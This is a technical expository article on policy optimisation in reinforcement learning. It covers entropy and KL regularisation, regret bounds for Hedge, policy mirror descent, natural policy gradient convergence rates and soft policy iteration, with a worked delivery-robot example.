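# Entropy regularisation and no-regret learning as foundations for policy optimisation in reinforcement learning

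## What policy optimisation is, and what entropy and regret measure

Policy optimisation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. These methods improve the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, by adjusting it directly over many steps. Engineers use them to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. Much of their theory comes from an older subject, online learning, which studies how to make the same decision repeatedly without knowing in advance what reward each choice will bring. Regret and entropy are central to that theory. Regret measures how much less reward a learner earned than the best fixed choice would have earned, and entropy measures how evenly the learner spreads its probability over the choices.

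### States, policies and values

The usual model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a delivery robot has a battery that is either charged or low. Every hour it can work or charge. Working on a charged battery earns a reward of 4 and drains the battery to low half the time. Working on a low battery is slow, so it earns only 1, and the battery stays low. Charging earns nothing and always leaves the battery charged.

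A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). Comparing policies requires reducing each sequence of future rewards to a single number. The standard choice is the discounted sum, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, the discount factor γ keeps an infinite sum finite and favours earlier rewards. 1 − γ can also be read as the probability that the process ends after the current step, so γ = 0.8 means a horizon of about five steps and γ = 0.99 about a hundred.

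The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward. If the discount factor γ is 0.8 and the robot always works, the value of the low state is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The value V of the charged state satisfies V = 4 + 0.8 × (½V + ½ × 5), so V = 10.

Suppose the robot, with its battery low, charges once and then goes back to always working. It earns nothing this hour and is in a state worth 10 the next, so this choice is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. This is a Q-value, the expected discounted reward from taking a given first action and then following the policy. Subtracting the state's value gives the advantage, here 8 − 5 = 3. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the advantage as how much better an action is, on average, than letting the policy choose.

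A positive advantage means that choosing the action more often in that state would improve the policy. If the robot charges whenever the battery is low and works otherwise, the values rise to about 14.3 (charged) and 11.4 (low). The value of the low state rises by 6.4, more than the advantage of 3, because the advantage measures the gain from departing from the old policy once, while the new policy departs from it every time the battery is low. Policy iteration, a classical method, switches to the action with the highest Q-value in every state and then recomputes the values. It works very well when the Q-values are accurate. When they are noisy estimates, switching completely can make the policy worse, so most of what follows concerns smaller steps.

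### Actors, critics and where the data comes from

We can compute the robot's four Q-values by hand because we know the rules of its MDP. In practice the rules are rarely known, and the agent must estimate values from experience. Many algorithms therefore maintain both an actor, which represents the policy, and a critic, which estimates the values. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), this pairing is used because the critic's estimates give the actor a steadier learning signal than raw rewards do. The paper's examples include trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

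TRPO and PPO are on-policy methods, which learn from actions the current policy has just taken and then collect new data. Off-policy methods also learn from stored experience that older policies or people produced. Soft actor-critic, a popular method for continuous control, is off-policy. Stored data greatly reduces the interaction needed, but it may include little information about the states the current policy now visits. Coverage is how well the data, or the starting distribution, includes the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

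The other practical distinction is whether the actor and critic are stored as tables or as neural networks. With two states and two actions, a table is enough, and any entry can be changed without affecting the rest. Most of the cleanest proofs concern this tabular case. A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so an adjustment made for one state shifts the policy in others. Šiška (2026) also warns in *Introduction to MDPs and RL* that two networks with nearly identical parameters can represent very different policies, which is a good reason to measure the size of an update by how much the policy changes rather than how much the parameters change.

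### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a policy in a given state is H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), where the sum is over actions and the logarithm is natural. For two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, it equals log 2, about 0.693, the maximum for two actions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.325. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy zero.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions: KL(π‖π′) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π′(a)). It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) costs

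0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368.

The KL divergence in the reverse direction is 0.511. Because its value depends on the direction, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, though people use it as one. KL(π‖π′) is infinite if π puts any probability on an action to which π′ assigns zero probability.

The KL divergence of 0.368 equals the maximum entropy, 0.693, minus the policy's own entropy, 0.325. The same relation holds whenever the comparison policy is uniform, so rewarding entropy is equivalent, up to a constant, to penalising KL divergence from the uniform policy, as *Will it Blend?* (2018) notes.

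### Entropy as a goal and entropy as a distance

A single formula covers both uses. Suppose the actions in some state have Q-values Q(a), and one looks for the policy that maximises expected Q minus a penalty β × KL(π‖π′), where π′ is a reference policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

π(a) ∝ π′(a) × exp(Q(a)/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to", the constant being whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. The solution is the reference policy with each action's probability scaled up or down by the exponential of its Q-value. What this does to learning depends on the choice of reference.

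If the reference policy is fixed and uniform, the penalty is an entropy bonus weighted by the temperature τ, and the solution is the Gibbs target, proportional to exp(Q/τ). The bonus changes which policy is optimal. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the optimal policy takes the better action only 73% of the time, and further training would not change that.

If the reference is the agent's own previous policy, the penalty limits how far one update can go. This is mirror descent with β = 1/η, where η is the step size, and applying it in every state of an MDP gives policy mirror descent. The penalty affects the updates but is not part of the goal. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021), which gives entropy and KL separate weights in one formula, notes that the KL term falls to zero once the policy reaches the optimum.

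Zorba and Valko (2026), in *An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic*, write out the update that uses both. Turned round for rewards, it reads

πₖ₊₁(a) ∝ πₖ(a)^(1−ητ) × exp(ηQ(a)),

a blend of the old policy and the Gibbs target. At η = 1/τ the old policy drops out altogether and only the Gibbs target remains. Below is the probability of the better action, again with values 1 and 0, under three settings.

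| Update | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, full step (τ = 1, η = 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| KL to previous policy, no bonus (τ = 0, η = 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Both (τ = 1, η = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The top two rows are identical after one update, which may be why they are easy to confuse. The temperature determines the final policy, while the step size determines how fast the policy reaches it. In the literature, "entropy regularisation" can refer to either row, and Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) deliberately use the term for both in *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes*.

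*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) notes that the actual aim of reinforcement learning is to maximise reward without the entropy bonus. It gives a bound which implies that the best policy with the bonus falls short of the true best by at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ), where |A| is the number of actions. For the robot with τ = 0.1, this limit is 0.35, against values above 11. At γ = 0.99, the same temperature allows a loss of up to 6.9, although values are then larger too.

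The distance penalty also helps when Q-values are noisy. After k mirror descent updates without an entropy bonus, the exponents add up, so the policy depends on the sum of all past Q-estimates. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) showed that a KL penalty implicitly averages Q-values in this way, so errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

In language model training, the KL penalty is often measured against a fixed model, the one that existed before reinforcement learning began. Because this reference never moves, the penalty changes the goal of the optimisation. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum, which is the base model's distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward.

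### Regret, and policies as decisions

In online learning, a learner chooses from the same set of actions in every round, then sees the reward each action would have given. Regret is the total reward the learner would have received by always choosing the single best action in hindsight, minus the total it actually received. If action A gave a reward of 1 in 60 out of 100 rounds, action B gave 1 in the other 40, and the learner collected 50, the regret is 10, or 0.1 per round.

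A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret per round tends to zero whatever the rewards are, even if an opponent picks them. Its total regret may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds, typically like the square root of that number. Hedge achieves this rate by multiplying each action's probability by the exponential of η times its reward and renormalising. In one state with no entropy bonus, Hedge's update is exactly the mirror descent update above. Regret is also used to study slot machines with fixed but unknown odds, where, Šiška notes, the best achievable growth is logarithmic. The assumption of fixed odds is too strong for policy optimisation, as the robot example will show.

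Training produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂, …, and each can be treated as a decision whose payoff is the reward it earns. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) starts from this idea, assuming that the transition probabilities are known but the rewards may change at every step. Its naive scheme treats each possible policy as one option and runs a no-regret learner over all of them. The regret per round after T rounds is acceptable, at most √(|S| log|A|/T) for |S| states and |A| actions. But the learner must store a weight for every policy, which is impractical because even twenty states with four actions each allow about 1.1 trillion policies.

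The solution is to place a separate learner in each state to choose among that state's few actions. In round k, the learner in state s chooses the distribution πₖ(·|s), and the payoff of each action is its Q-value under πₖ. The environment stays the same from round to round, but the payoffs change as the other learners update, because a Q-value depends on what the policy does in other states. For example, charging a low battery was worth 8 while the robot always worked, and 11.4 after it changed its policy. The payoffs therefore don't come from a fixed distribution, but a guarantee that holds for any sequence of rewards still applies.

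### What a convergence guarantee contains

A convergence guarantee is a theorem that bounds how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one. Šiška proves a good specimen for policy mirror descent with estimated advantages. In terms of rewards, after N updates,

shortfall of the best policy so far ≤ (1/N) × (α + D/η)/(1 − γ) + 4δ/(1 − γ)².

Here α is how far the starting policy's value is below the optimum, and D is the KL divergence from the optimal policy to the starting one, both averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. The error δ is the largest mistake in the estimated advantages at each update, averaged over the updates.

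This theorem assumes that the update is solved exactly in every state, that the step size is at most 1/τ, and that δ is small across all states and actions. The last assumption is strong, and it removes the need for a coverage condition. Zorba and Valko study an actor that takes one gradient step per update, and they do need such a condition. They assume that the starting distribution gives enough weight to the states that the optimal policy visits.

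The theorem bounds the shortfall in value with the entropy bonus included. This does not by itself bound the shortfall in plain reward.

The rate is how fast the bound shrinks as the number of updates N grows. Halving the first term takes twice as many updates at a rate of 1/N, four times as many at 1/√N, and 32 times as many at the N^(−1/5) rate that Zorba and Valko obtain. The second term in Šiška's bound does not shrink with N unless the estimates improve, and its constant is large. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 contributes 400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so in that case the bound is true but uninformative.

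Guarantees also differ in which policy they cover. Šiška's covers the best iterate, meaning the best policy seen at any point in training. With exact advantages, each policy is at least as good as the one before, so the best iterate is the last. With errors in the advantages, any iterate could be the best, and finding it means testing them all. Regret arguments most naturally concern the average iterate, a mixture that picks one of the policies at random and follows it throughout. Practitioners usually deploy the last iterate, or something close to it.

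### Proofs, experiments and training reports

A proof holds under its assumptions, but whether neural network training comes close to meeting them is an empirical question. A controlled experiment can address it by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed. Neu and colleagues ran a small experiment on a grid where the agent could collect a reward of 5, 50 or 200 depending on how far it travelled. They compared several entropy-based algorithms over a range of step sizes, with 20 random runs for each. With very small steps, every algorithm earned little reward. With very large steps, the agent settled on the reward of 50. With intermediate steps, the algorithms sometimes found the reward of 200, except for the version with a fixed uniform reference policy and a fixed penalty weight, which never did. This result fits the distinction between goal and path, but it comes from one toy grid, and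 Neu and colleagues caution that the comparison may not carry over to other variants or other sources of error.

Reports from large training runs describe the systems people actually use, at a scale no academic experiment matches, but they rarely isolate the effect of any one method. A developer may use an entropy bonus, a KL penalty relative to the starting model and a cap on update size in the same run, and readers cannot work out the effect of each from a single final score.

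## Proofs with exact values: a no-regret learner at every state

The simplest tabular proofs also assume that the agent can compute the exact Q-value of every action in every state before each update. The agent then doesn't need to estimate values or explore, so the proofs only have to show how well the updates work. They start with the regret of a single Hedge learner and then combine the regrets of the learners in all the states.

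### Hedge and its regret

A regret guarantee must hold even against an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm, which rules out any learner that puts all its probability on one action in each round. With two actions, the opponent can give a reward of 0 to the action the learner is about to take and 1 to the other. After 100 rounds the learner has earned nothing, while taking the better action every time would have earned at least 50. A no-regret learner therefore has to spread its probability over the actions and shift it gradually.

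Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, starts from the uniform distribution. If gₖ(a) is the reward of action a in round k, the update is

πₖ₊₁(a) = πₖ(a) × exp(η gₖ(a)) / Zₖ, with Zₖ = Σ πₖ(a) exp(η gₖ(a)).

In the earlier example of two actions worth 1 and 0, with η = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by e (about 2.72), so its probability rose from 0.50 to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95.

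The regret bound follows from watching how far the learner is from a fixed competitor p, which can be the distribution that always takes the best action in hindsight. Write p·g for the expected reward Σ p(a) g(a). Taking logarithms of the update gives

KL(p‖πₖ) − KL(p‖πₖ₊₁) = η p·gₖ − log Zₖ.

If rewards lie between 0 and B, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma gives log Zₖ ≤ η πₖ·gₖ + η²B²/8. Substituting this and dividing by η,

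p·gₖ − πₖ·gₖ ≤ (1/η) × [KL(p‖πₖ) − KL(p‖πₖ₊₁)] + ηB²/8.

The left side is the regret of a single round. If the competitor beats the learner by a wide margin, the inequality forces the learner to move closer to the competitor. It can't keep doing that for ever, because KL divergence is never negative and starts at log|A| at most. Adding up T rounds, the KL terms cancel in pairs and leave

regret ≤ log|A|/η + ηB²T/8.

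A small η makes the first term large, since the learner is slow to leave the uniform distribution. A large η makes the second term large, since the learner changes its policy too much after each round. The bound is smallest at η = √(8 log|A|/T)/B, where the regret is at most B√(T log|A|/2). For two actions and 100 rounds of rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 5.9, with η about 0.24. For 10,000 rounds it is 59, or 0.006 per round.

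### Hedge as mirror descent

Mirror descent needs a way to measure the length of a step, and it builds one from a convex function h, the mirror map. The distance from q to p is the height of h at p above the tangent to h at q:

D(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ∇h(q)·(p − q).

If h is the negative entropy, Σ p(a) log p(a), its gradient at q has components log q(a) + 1. The q log q terms in the Bregman divergence D(p, q) then cancel, leaving the KL divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)). Each round of mirror descent picks the p that maximises η p·gₖ − D(p, πₖ). The solution is Hedge's update, which adds η gₖ(a) to each log-probability and then shifts them all by the same amount so that the probabilities sum to one.

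Other mirror maps give other algorithms. If the mirror map is half the sum of the squared probabilities, D is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the update adds η gₖ(a) to each probability and then moves to the nearest valid distribution. An advantage of KL divergence is that the starting distance grows slowly with the number of actions, since going from 10 actions to 1,000 only triples log|A|.

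### From one decision to a whole MDP

The link between a single state and the value of a whole policy is the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and other authors credit to Sham Kakade and John Langford (2002). Let π and π′ be two policies, with values V and V′ from some starting state. Then

V − V′ = (1/(1−γ)) × Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A′(s,a),

where A′ is the advantage under π′ and d(s) is the fraction of discounted time that π spends in state s. The proof follows π and looks at each step t. The advantage A′ at that step is the expected value of rₜ + γV′(sₜ₊₁) − V′(sₜ). Multiply by γ^t and add up all the steps, and every V′ term cancels except the first, which leaves the total reward of π minus V′(s₀).

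The delivery robot from the previous section provides a check. The old policy always works, and the new one charges whenever the battery is low. Charging has an advantage of 3 under the old policy. Starting from a low battery, the new policy makes about 2.14 discounted visits to the low state. Multiplying the visits by the advantage gives about 6.4, which equals the rise in value.

Now apply the lemma with the optimal policy π* in place of π and the agent's current policy πₖ in place of π′. The average advantage of π* in a state is its expected Q-value minus the expected Q-value of πₖ, so

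V* − Vₖ = (1/(1−γ)) × Σₛ d*(s) × [π*(·|s)·Qₖ(s,·) − πₖ(·|s)·Qₖ(s,·)].

The bracket is the one-round regret of a learner in state s whose rewards are the Q-values Qₖ. The weights d*(s) depend on where the optimal policy goes and on nothing the agent does, so they are the same in every round. The sum over rounds can therefore move inside the sum over states:

Σₖ (V* − Vₖ) = (1/(1−γ)) × Σₛ d*(s) × (regret of the learner in state s).

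If every state's learner has low regret, the average policy is nearly optimal. We don't need to know d*, because the same regret bound holds in every state. The lemma also works in the other direction, but then the weights are the agent's own state visits, which change after each update, so the sum no longer splits into one regret per state.

With rewards between 0 and 1, Q-values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so Hedge's bound gives an average shortfall of at most √(log|A|/(2T))/(1−γ)². This bound does not depend on the number of states, but its constant is large. With γ = 0.9 and two actions, guaranteeing an average shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 350,000 rounds.

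Using Q-values as the payoffs matters as much as using Hedge. A learner that received only immediate rewards in the robot's low state would get 1 for working and 0 for charging, and would learn never to charge. Q-values also include the later benefit of a full battery. The first updates below use η = 1 and start from a policy that picks each action with probability 0.5.

| Updates | P(charge) when low | P(work) when charged | Q(charge) − Q(work) when low | Value when low | Value when charged |
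|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.57 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 11.1 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 11.3 | 14.2 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 11.4 | 14.3 |

At first, charging is only slightly better than working, because a full battery is worth little when the robot wastes it half the time. Once the learner in the charged state learns to work, the advantage of charging triples.

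### When the rewards change as well

Even-Dar and colleagues used this argument for their harder problem, in which the transition probabilities are known but an adversary can change the rewards at every step. The agent sees the whole reward function after acting and aims to earn nearly as much undiscounted reward per step as the best single policy in hindsight. *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2004) gives the example of a long road trip in which the roads are fixed, the traffic keeps changing, and the radio reports all the traffic. The 2009 version adds the example of a shop whose manager can predict demand but not prices or storage costs.

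Each state's learner receives Q-values computed from the latest rewards. Since there is no discounting, these measure how much a first action gains over the policy's long-run average reward. The analysis needs an extra step because the formula above compares policies as if each had been running for ever, but the agent has only just switched to its current policy, and its state still depends on the policies it followed earlier.

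Two assumptions deal with this. One is that the MDP forgets its past: under any policy, the difference between two state distributions shrinks by a factor of at least e every m steps, where m is called the mixing time. The other is that the learners change slowly, by at most √(log|A|/t) in round t, so that the agent's actual state distribution keeps pace with the current policy. The reward per step then falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

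4m²√(log|A|/T) + √(3m log|A|/T) + 4m/T.

With m = 5, two actions and a million steps, the bound is about 0.087, almost all of it from the first term, which accounts for lagging behind one's own policy. The second term is a little too small because it uses a version of the regret bound with the payoff range inside the square root, whereas Hedge's regret grows in proportion to the range. Correcting it does not change the order of the whole bound.

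Chandrasekaran and Tewari (2022), in *Learning in Online MDPs*, replaced the forgetting assumption with a weaker one, that the agent can get from any state to any other. They obtained the same √T growth in total regret, although their algorithm for random transitions takes exponential time.

The assumption of fixed transition probabilities is harder to drop. If they change from round to round, the optimal policy's visit frequencies change too, and the weights d*(s) no longer factor out of the sum. A learner with low regret on its Q-values could then still do badly in the rounds when the optimal policy visits its state most often. The 2004 paper states that achieving low regret becomes NP-hard even if the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, which means that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The 2009 version does not include this result.

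Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, wrote that the proof "seems to have gaps". It assumes the learner must choose a complete deterministic policy before it sees its state, but an online learner only has to choose an action for its current state. They did not prove the opposite. Their algorithm has regret proportional to √T under a mixing assumption, but is efficient only when the set of competing policies is small enough to list. They called the general case an open problem.

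### Natural policy gradient

If the rewards are fixed, as in an ordinary MDP, the same updates also arise from applying the natural policy gradient to a softmax table. The table stores a score θ(s,a) for each state and action, and π(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). The scores can take any value, so gradient methods apply directly. The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, uses the Fisher information matrix to correct the ordinary gradient for how strongly each score affects the policy's probabilities.

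Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out the update for softmax tables and found exactly Hedge in every state:

πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) × exp(η Qₖ(s,a)).

The natural policy gradient update is the same whether it is written with advantages or Q-values, because Q and the advantage differ by a constant within each state, and normalisation removes that constant. Natural policy gradient is therefore the same algorithm as policy mirror descent with KL divergence. When steps are small, it is also closely related to TRPO.

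Starting from the uniform policy, after T updates,

V* − V_T ≤ log|A|/((1−γ)ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T).

Agarwal and colleagues write the first term as log|A|/(ηT) because their step size is (1−γ) times the η used here. Any η of at least (1−γ) log|A| makes the total at most 2/((1−γ)²T). At γ = 0.9, reaching an error of 0.1 then takes at most 2,000 updates, compared with 350,000 under the general regret bound. At γ = 0.99, it takes up to 200,000.

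The improvement from 1/√T to 1/T comes from the log Z term. Hedge's general proof has to allow for an opponent who makes log Z costly in every round, for instance by reversing the rewards each time, and only a small step size limits the damage. In a fixed MDP there is no such opponent. Write the update with advantages as payoffs, so that Zₖ(s) = Σ πₖ(a|s) exp(ηAₖ(s,a)). The average advantage under the current policy is zero, and the exponential function is convex, so log Zₖ(s) is never negative. Applying the performance difference lemma to two successive policies gives

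(1/η) × Σₛ d*(s) log Zₖ(s) ≤ Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ,

where both values are averages over starting states drawn from d*. What was a cost in the regret bound is now at most the improvement in value during that round. Values can rise by no more than 1/(1−γ) in total, so the costs of all rounds together stay below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are and however large η is.

The same inequality holds for every starting state, so the value of every state never decreases from one update to the next. The last policy therefore performs at least as well as the average over all the policies, and a bound on that average also applies to the last policy. Both steps depend on exact Q-values.

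The bound is a worst case. For the robot, whose rewards go up to 4, it guarantees an error of at most 0.09 after about 1,200 updates with η = 1, while the table shows that three were enough. Yet no proof can improve on 1/T for a constant step size without assuming more about the MDP, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey. One state with two actions shows why. If their Q-values differ by Δ, the worse action still has a probability of roughly e^(−ηΔT) after T updates, and taking it loses Δ, so the expected loss is about Δe^(−ηΔT). This is small when Δ is large, because the worse action quickly becomes rare, and also when Δ is tiny, because the two actions are almost equally good. The loss is largest at Δ = 1/(ηT), where it is about 1/(eηT).

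### The ordinary gradient can be far slower

Without the Fisher correction, the gradient for the score θ(s,a) is d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s,a)/(1−γ). An action that the policy rarely takes has a small gradient, however good it is. In the two-action example with values 1 and 0 and η = 1, the ordinary gradient raises the probability of the better action to 0.62, 0.73 and 0.80 over the first three steps, compared with 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for Hedge. After 100 steps, the ordinary gradient still gives the worse action a probability of about 0.5%.

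The difference is much larger when the better action starts with a low probability. If that probability is 0.01, Hedge multiplies the action's odds by e at each update and makes it the more likely action after five updates, while the ordinary gradient takes more than 50.

In a long MDP these delays compound. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the ordinary softmax gradient does reach the optimum eventually, provided that the starting distribution covers every state, but they gave no rate and conjectured that it could be exponentially slow. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved something worse. They built an MDP with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

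(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average error down to 0.07, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The horizon 1/(1−γ) sits in an exponent of an exponent. The gradients are exact, the initial policy is uniform, and training starts from all states equally often, so neither noise nor poor coverage explains the slowness.

Their MDP is a chain in which good decisions early on depend on good decisions later. The number of updates each main state needs to settle is at least of the order of the number needed by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If the first main state needs 1,000 updates, then, ignoring constants, the state twenty places further along needs more than 10^170. The result applies to step sizes below (1−γ)²/5 and to γ above 0.96.

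As Li and colleagues point out, a better proven rate for the natural gradient might only have meant that nobody had yet found a good proof for the ordinary gradient. Their lower bound for the ordinary gradient, together with the upper bound for the natural gradient, shows that the natural gradient converges faster, at least in the worst case. They designed their MDP to be hard, and the theorem does not show how often practical problems resemble it.

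### Larger steps and policy iteration

The 1/T bound places no upper limit on η. In the two-action example, a single update with η = 10 raises the better action's probability from 0.5 to 0.99995. As η → ∞, all the probability goes to the action with the highest Q-value, and the update becomes policy iteration. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that this limit holds whether the Q-values are exact or estimated.

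With exact Q-values, policy iteration's worst error over all states shrinks by a factor of at least γ in each round. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, showed how close policy mirror descent comes to that rate. For the KL version, their proof reduces to one inequality:

errorₖ₊₁ ≤ γ × errorₖ + (1/ηₖ) × maxₛ KL(greedy‖πₖ).

Here the error is the largest shortfall in any state, and "greedy" is the policy that takes the action with the highest current Q-value. The first term is what policy iteration achieves. The second comes from the KL penalty and shrinks as the step grows. If the steps grow fast enough, mirror descent matches policy iteration's rate, whatever the mirror map. At γ = 0.9, reducing the error from its maximum of 10 to 0.1 takes about 44 rounds, compared with 2,000 under the constant-step bound.

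The required step size depends on the current policy. When the greedy action has probability 0.01, KL(greedy‖πₖ) is log 100, about 4.6, and the step must be large enough to offset it. Johnson and colleagues proved that this dependence is unavoidable for the KL version. Xiao's *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) had earlier proved a geometric rate, in which the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, using step sizes that grow on a schedule fixed in advance. But Xiao's factor depends on how well the starting distribution covers the optimal policy's states, and in some MDPs it worsens as the number of states grows. The inequality above avoids this because it bounds the error at the worst state directly, without the performance difference lemma.

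Johnson and colleagues also proved that, for any n, there is an MDP with 2n + 1 states in which the error after k < n rounds is at least half of γ^k times the initial error, whatever the step sizes. This lower bound can only hold for early rounds because policy iteration reaches the exact optimum after finitely many rounds.

The same pattern appears in tasks that end after a fixed number H of steps. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) proves an error of order H²/T for a constant step size and a geometric rate for growing step sizes. None of these results uses an entropy bonus.

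When the Q-values are exact and the rewards fixed, the KL penalty only slows the agent down. Policy iteration would have solved the robot's problem in one update, since under the uniform policy charging was already worth 6.5 and working 6.0. The penalty is useful when rewards change or Q-values are estimated. If rewards change, an opponent can exploit a learner that always switches to the latest best action, because its choices are predictable. If the robot had underestimated the value of charging by 0.6, policy iteration would have switched entirely to working, the wrong action, while Hedge with η = 1 would have lowered the probability of charging only from 0.50 to about 0.48.

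### Whether the policy itself settles

All these bounds concern values. If several policies are optimal, the values could converge while the policy keeps moving among them. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, proved that the policies themselves converge to a single optimal policy, with any constant step size and any of a broad class of mirror maps. An earlier proof covered only the KL version.

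For KL divergence, the reason follows from the sum form of the update, which *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes as πₖ₊₁ ∝ π₀ × exp(Σ ηᵢQᵢ). The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends on the sum of past differences between their Q-values. If both actions are optimal, each difference is at most γ times the largest error in the values in that round, so the ratio converges if those errors have a finite sum. The 1/k bound is too weak to guarantee this, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

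Li and Wei therefore needed a faster rate for the final phase of training. For KL divergence, they showed that the error eventually shrinks roughly like e^(−ηΔk), where Δ is the smallest gap in any state between the values of the optimal action and the best suboptimal action. This is consistent with the 1/T lower bound, because the problem in that bound can depend on the number of updates, while the exponential rate holds for a fixed problem. If two actions are tied for optimal, both keep some probability in the limit, in proportions that depend on the starting policy and the Q-values encountered during training.

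The choice of distance also determines whether the policy ever becomes exactly optimal. With KL divergence it never does, because the worse action's probability keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Li and Wei proved that with squared distance the policy becomes optimal after finitely many updates and then stops changing. In the two-action example with η = 1, this takes one update. Adding the values 1 and 0 to the probabilities gives (1.5, 0.5), and the nearest valid distribution is (1, 0).

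## Proofs with an entropy bonus: faster convergence to a slightly different goal

Without an entropy bonus, policy mirror descent with a constant step size has no better general rate than 1/T, and its final policy can depend on the initial one. An entropy bonus removes both problems, because the regularised objective has exactly one optimal policy and the error shrinks by a constant factor at every update. But that policy does not earn the most reward. Getting close to the true optimum requires a low temperature, which removes most of the speed gain if the step size is fixed.

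### The soft Bellman equations

The entropy-regularised objective is the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + τH(π(·|s)). Equivalently, each action pays r(s,a) − τ log π(a|s), so an action that the policy rarely takes pays extra. At τ = 0.5, an action with probability 0.1 brings a bonus of 1.15. The value and Q-value of a policy then satisfy

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) × [Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s)],

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (expected V of the next state).

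In an ordinary MDP, the optimal value of a state is the largest of its optimal Q-values. With the bonus, the best choice in each state is the Gibbs target, and substituting it into the first equation gives

V*(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q*(s,a)/τ), with π*(a|s) = exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/τ).

This log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. It is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most τ log|A|. For two actions with Q-values 1 and 0, it equals 1.31 at τ = 1, 1.06 at τ = 0.5 and 1.000005 at τ = 0.1.

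The equations have a unique solution for the same reason as the ordinary Bellman equations. If every Q-value changes by at most ε, the log-sum-exp changes by at most ε, and discounting multiplies that change by γ. Each round of substitution therefore multiplies the largest error in the Q-values by at most γ.

For the delivery robot at τ = 1, the optimal soft values are about 14.9 (charged) and 12.2 (low). Under the corresponding policy, the robot works 95% of the time when its battery is charged and charges 76% of the time when it is low.

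### The soft policy iteration theorem

*Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proved that alternating two steps leads to the optimal policy. The evaluation step applies the soft Bellman equations for the current policy until its Q-values stop changing. For each state, the improvement step then picks, from a set Π of allowed policies, the one with the smallest KL divergence to the Gibbs target exp(Q/τ). If Π contains every policy, it picks the target itself.

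The proof starts from the fact that the old policy is also in Π, so the new policy must be at least as close to the target as the old one. Writing out the two KL divergences and cancelling the normalising constant gives, in every state,

Σ πnew(a|s) × [Qold(s,a) − τ log πnew(a|s)] ≥ Vold(s).

Following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one is therefore at least as good as keeping the old one. Applying the inequality again at each later state shows that the new policy's Q-values are at least as high as the old policy's for every state and action. Since Q-values are bounded, the sequence converges. At the limit, no policy in Π does better over one step, and the same repeated argument shows that none does better overall.

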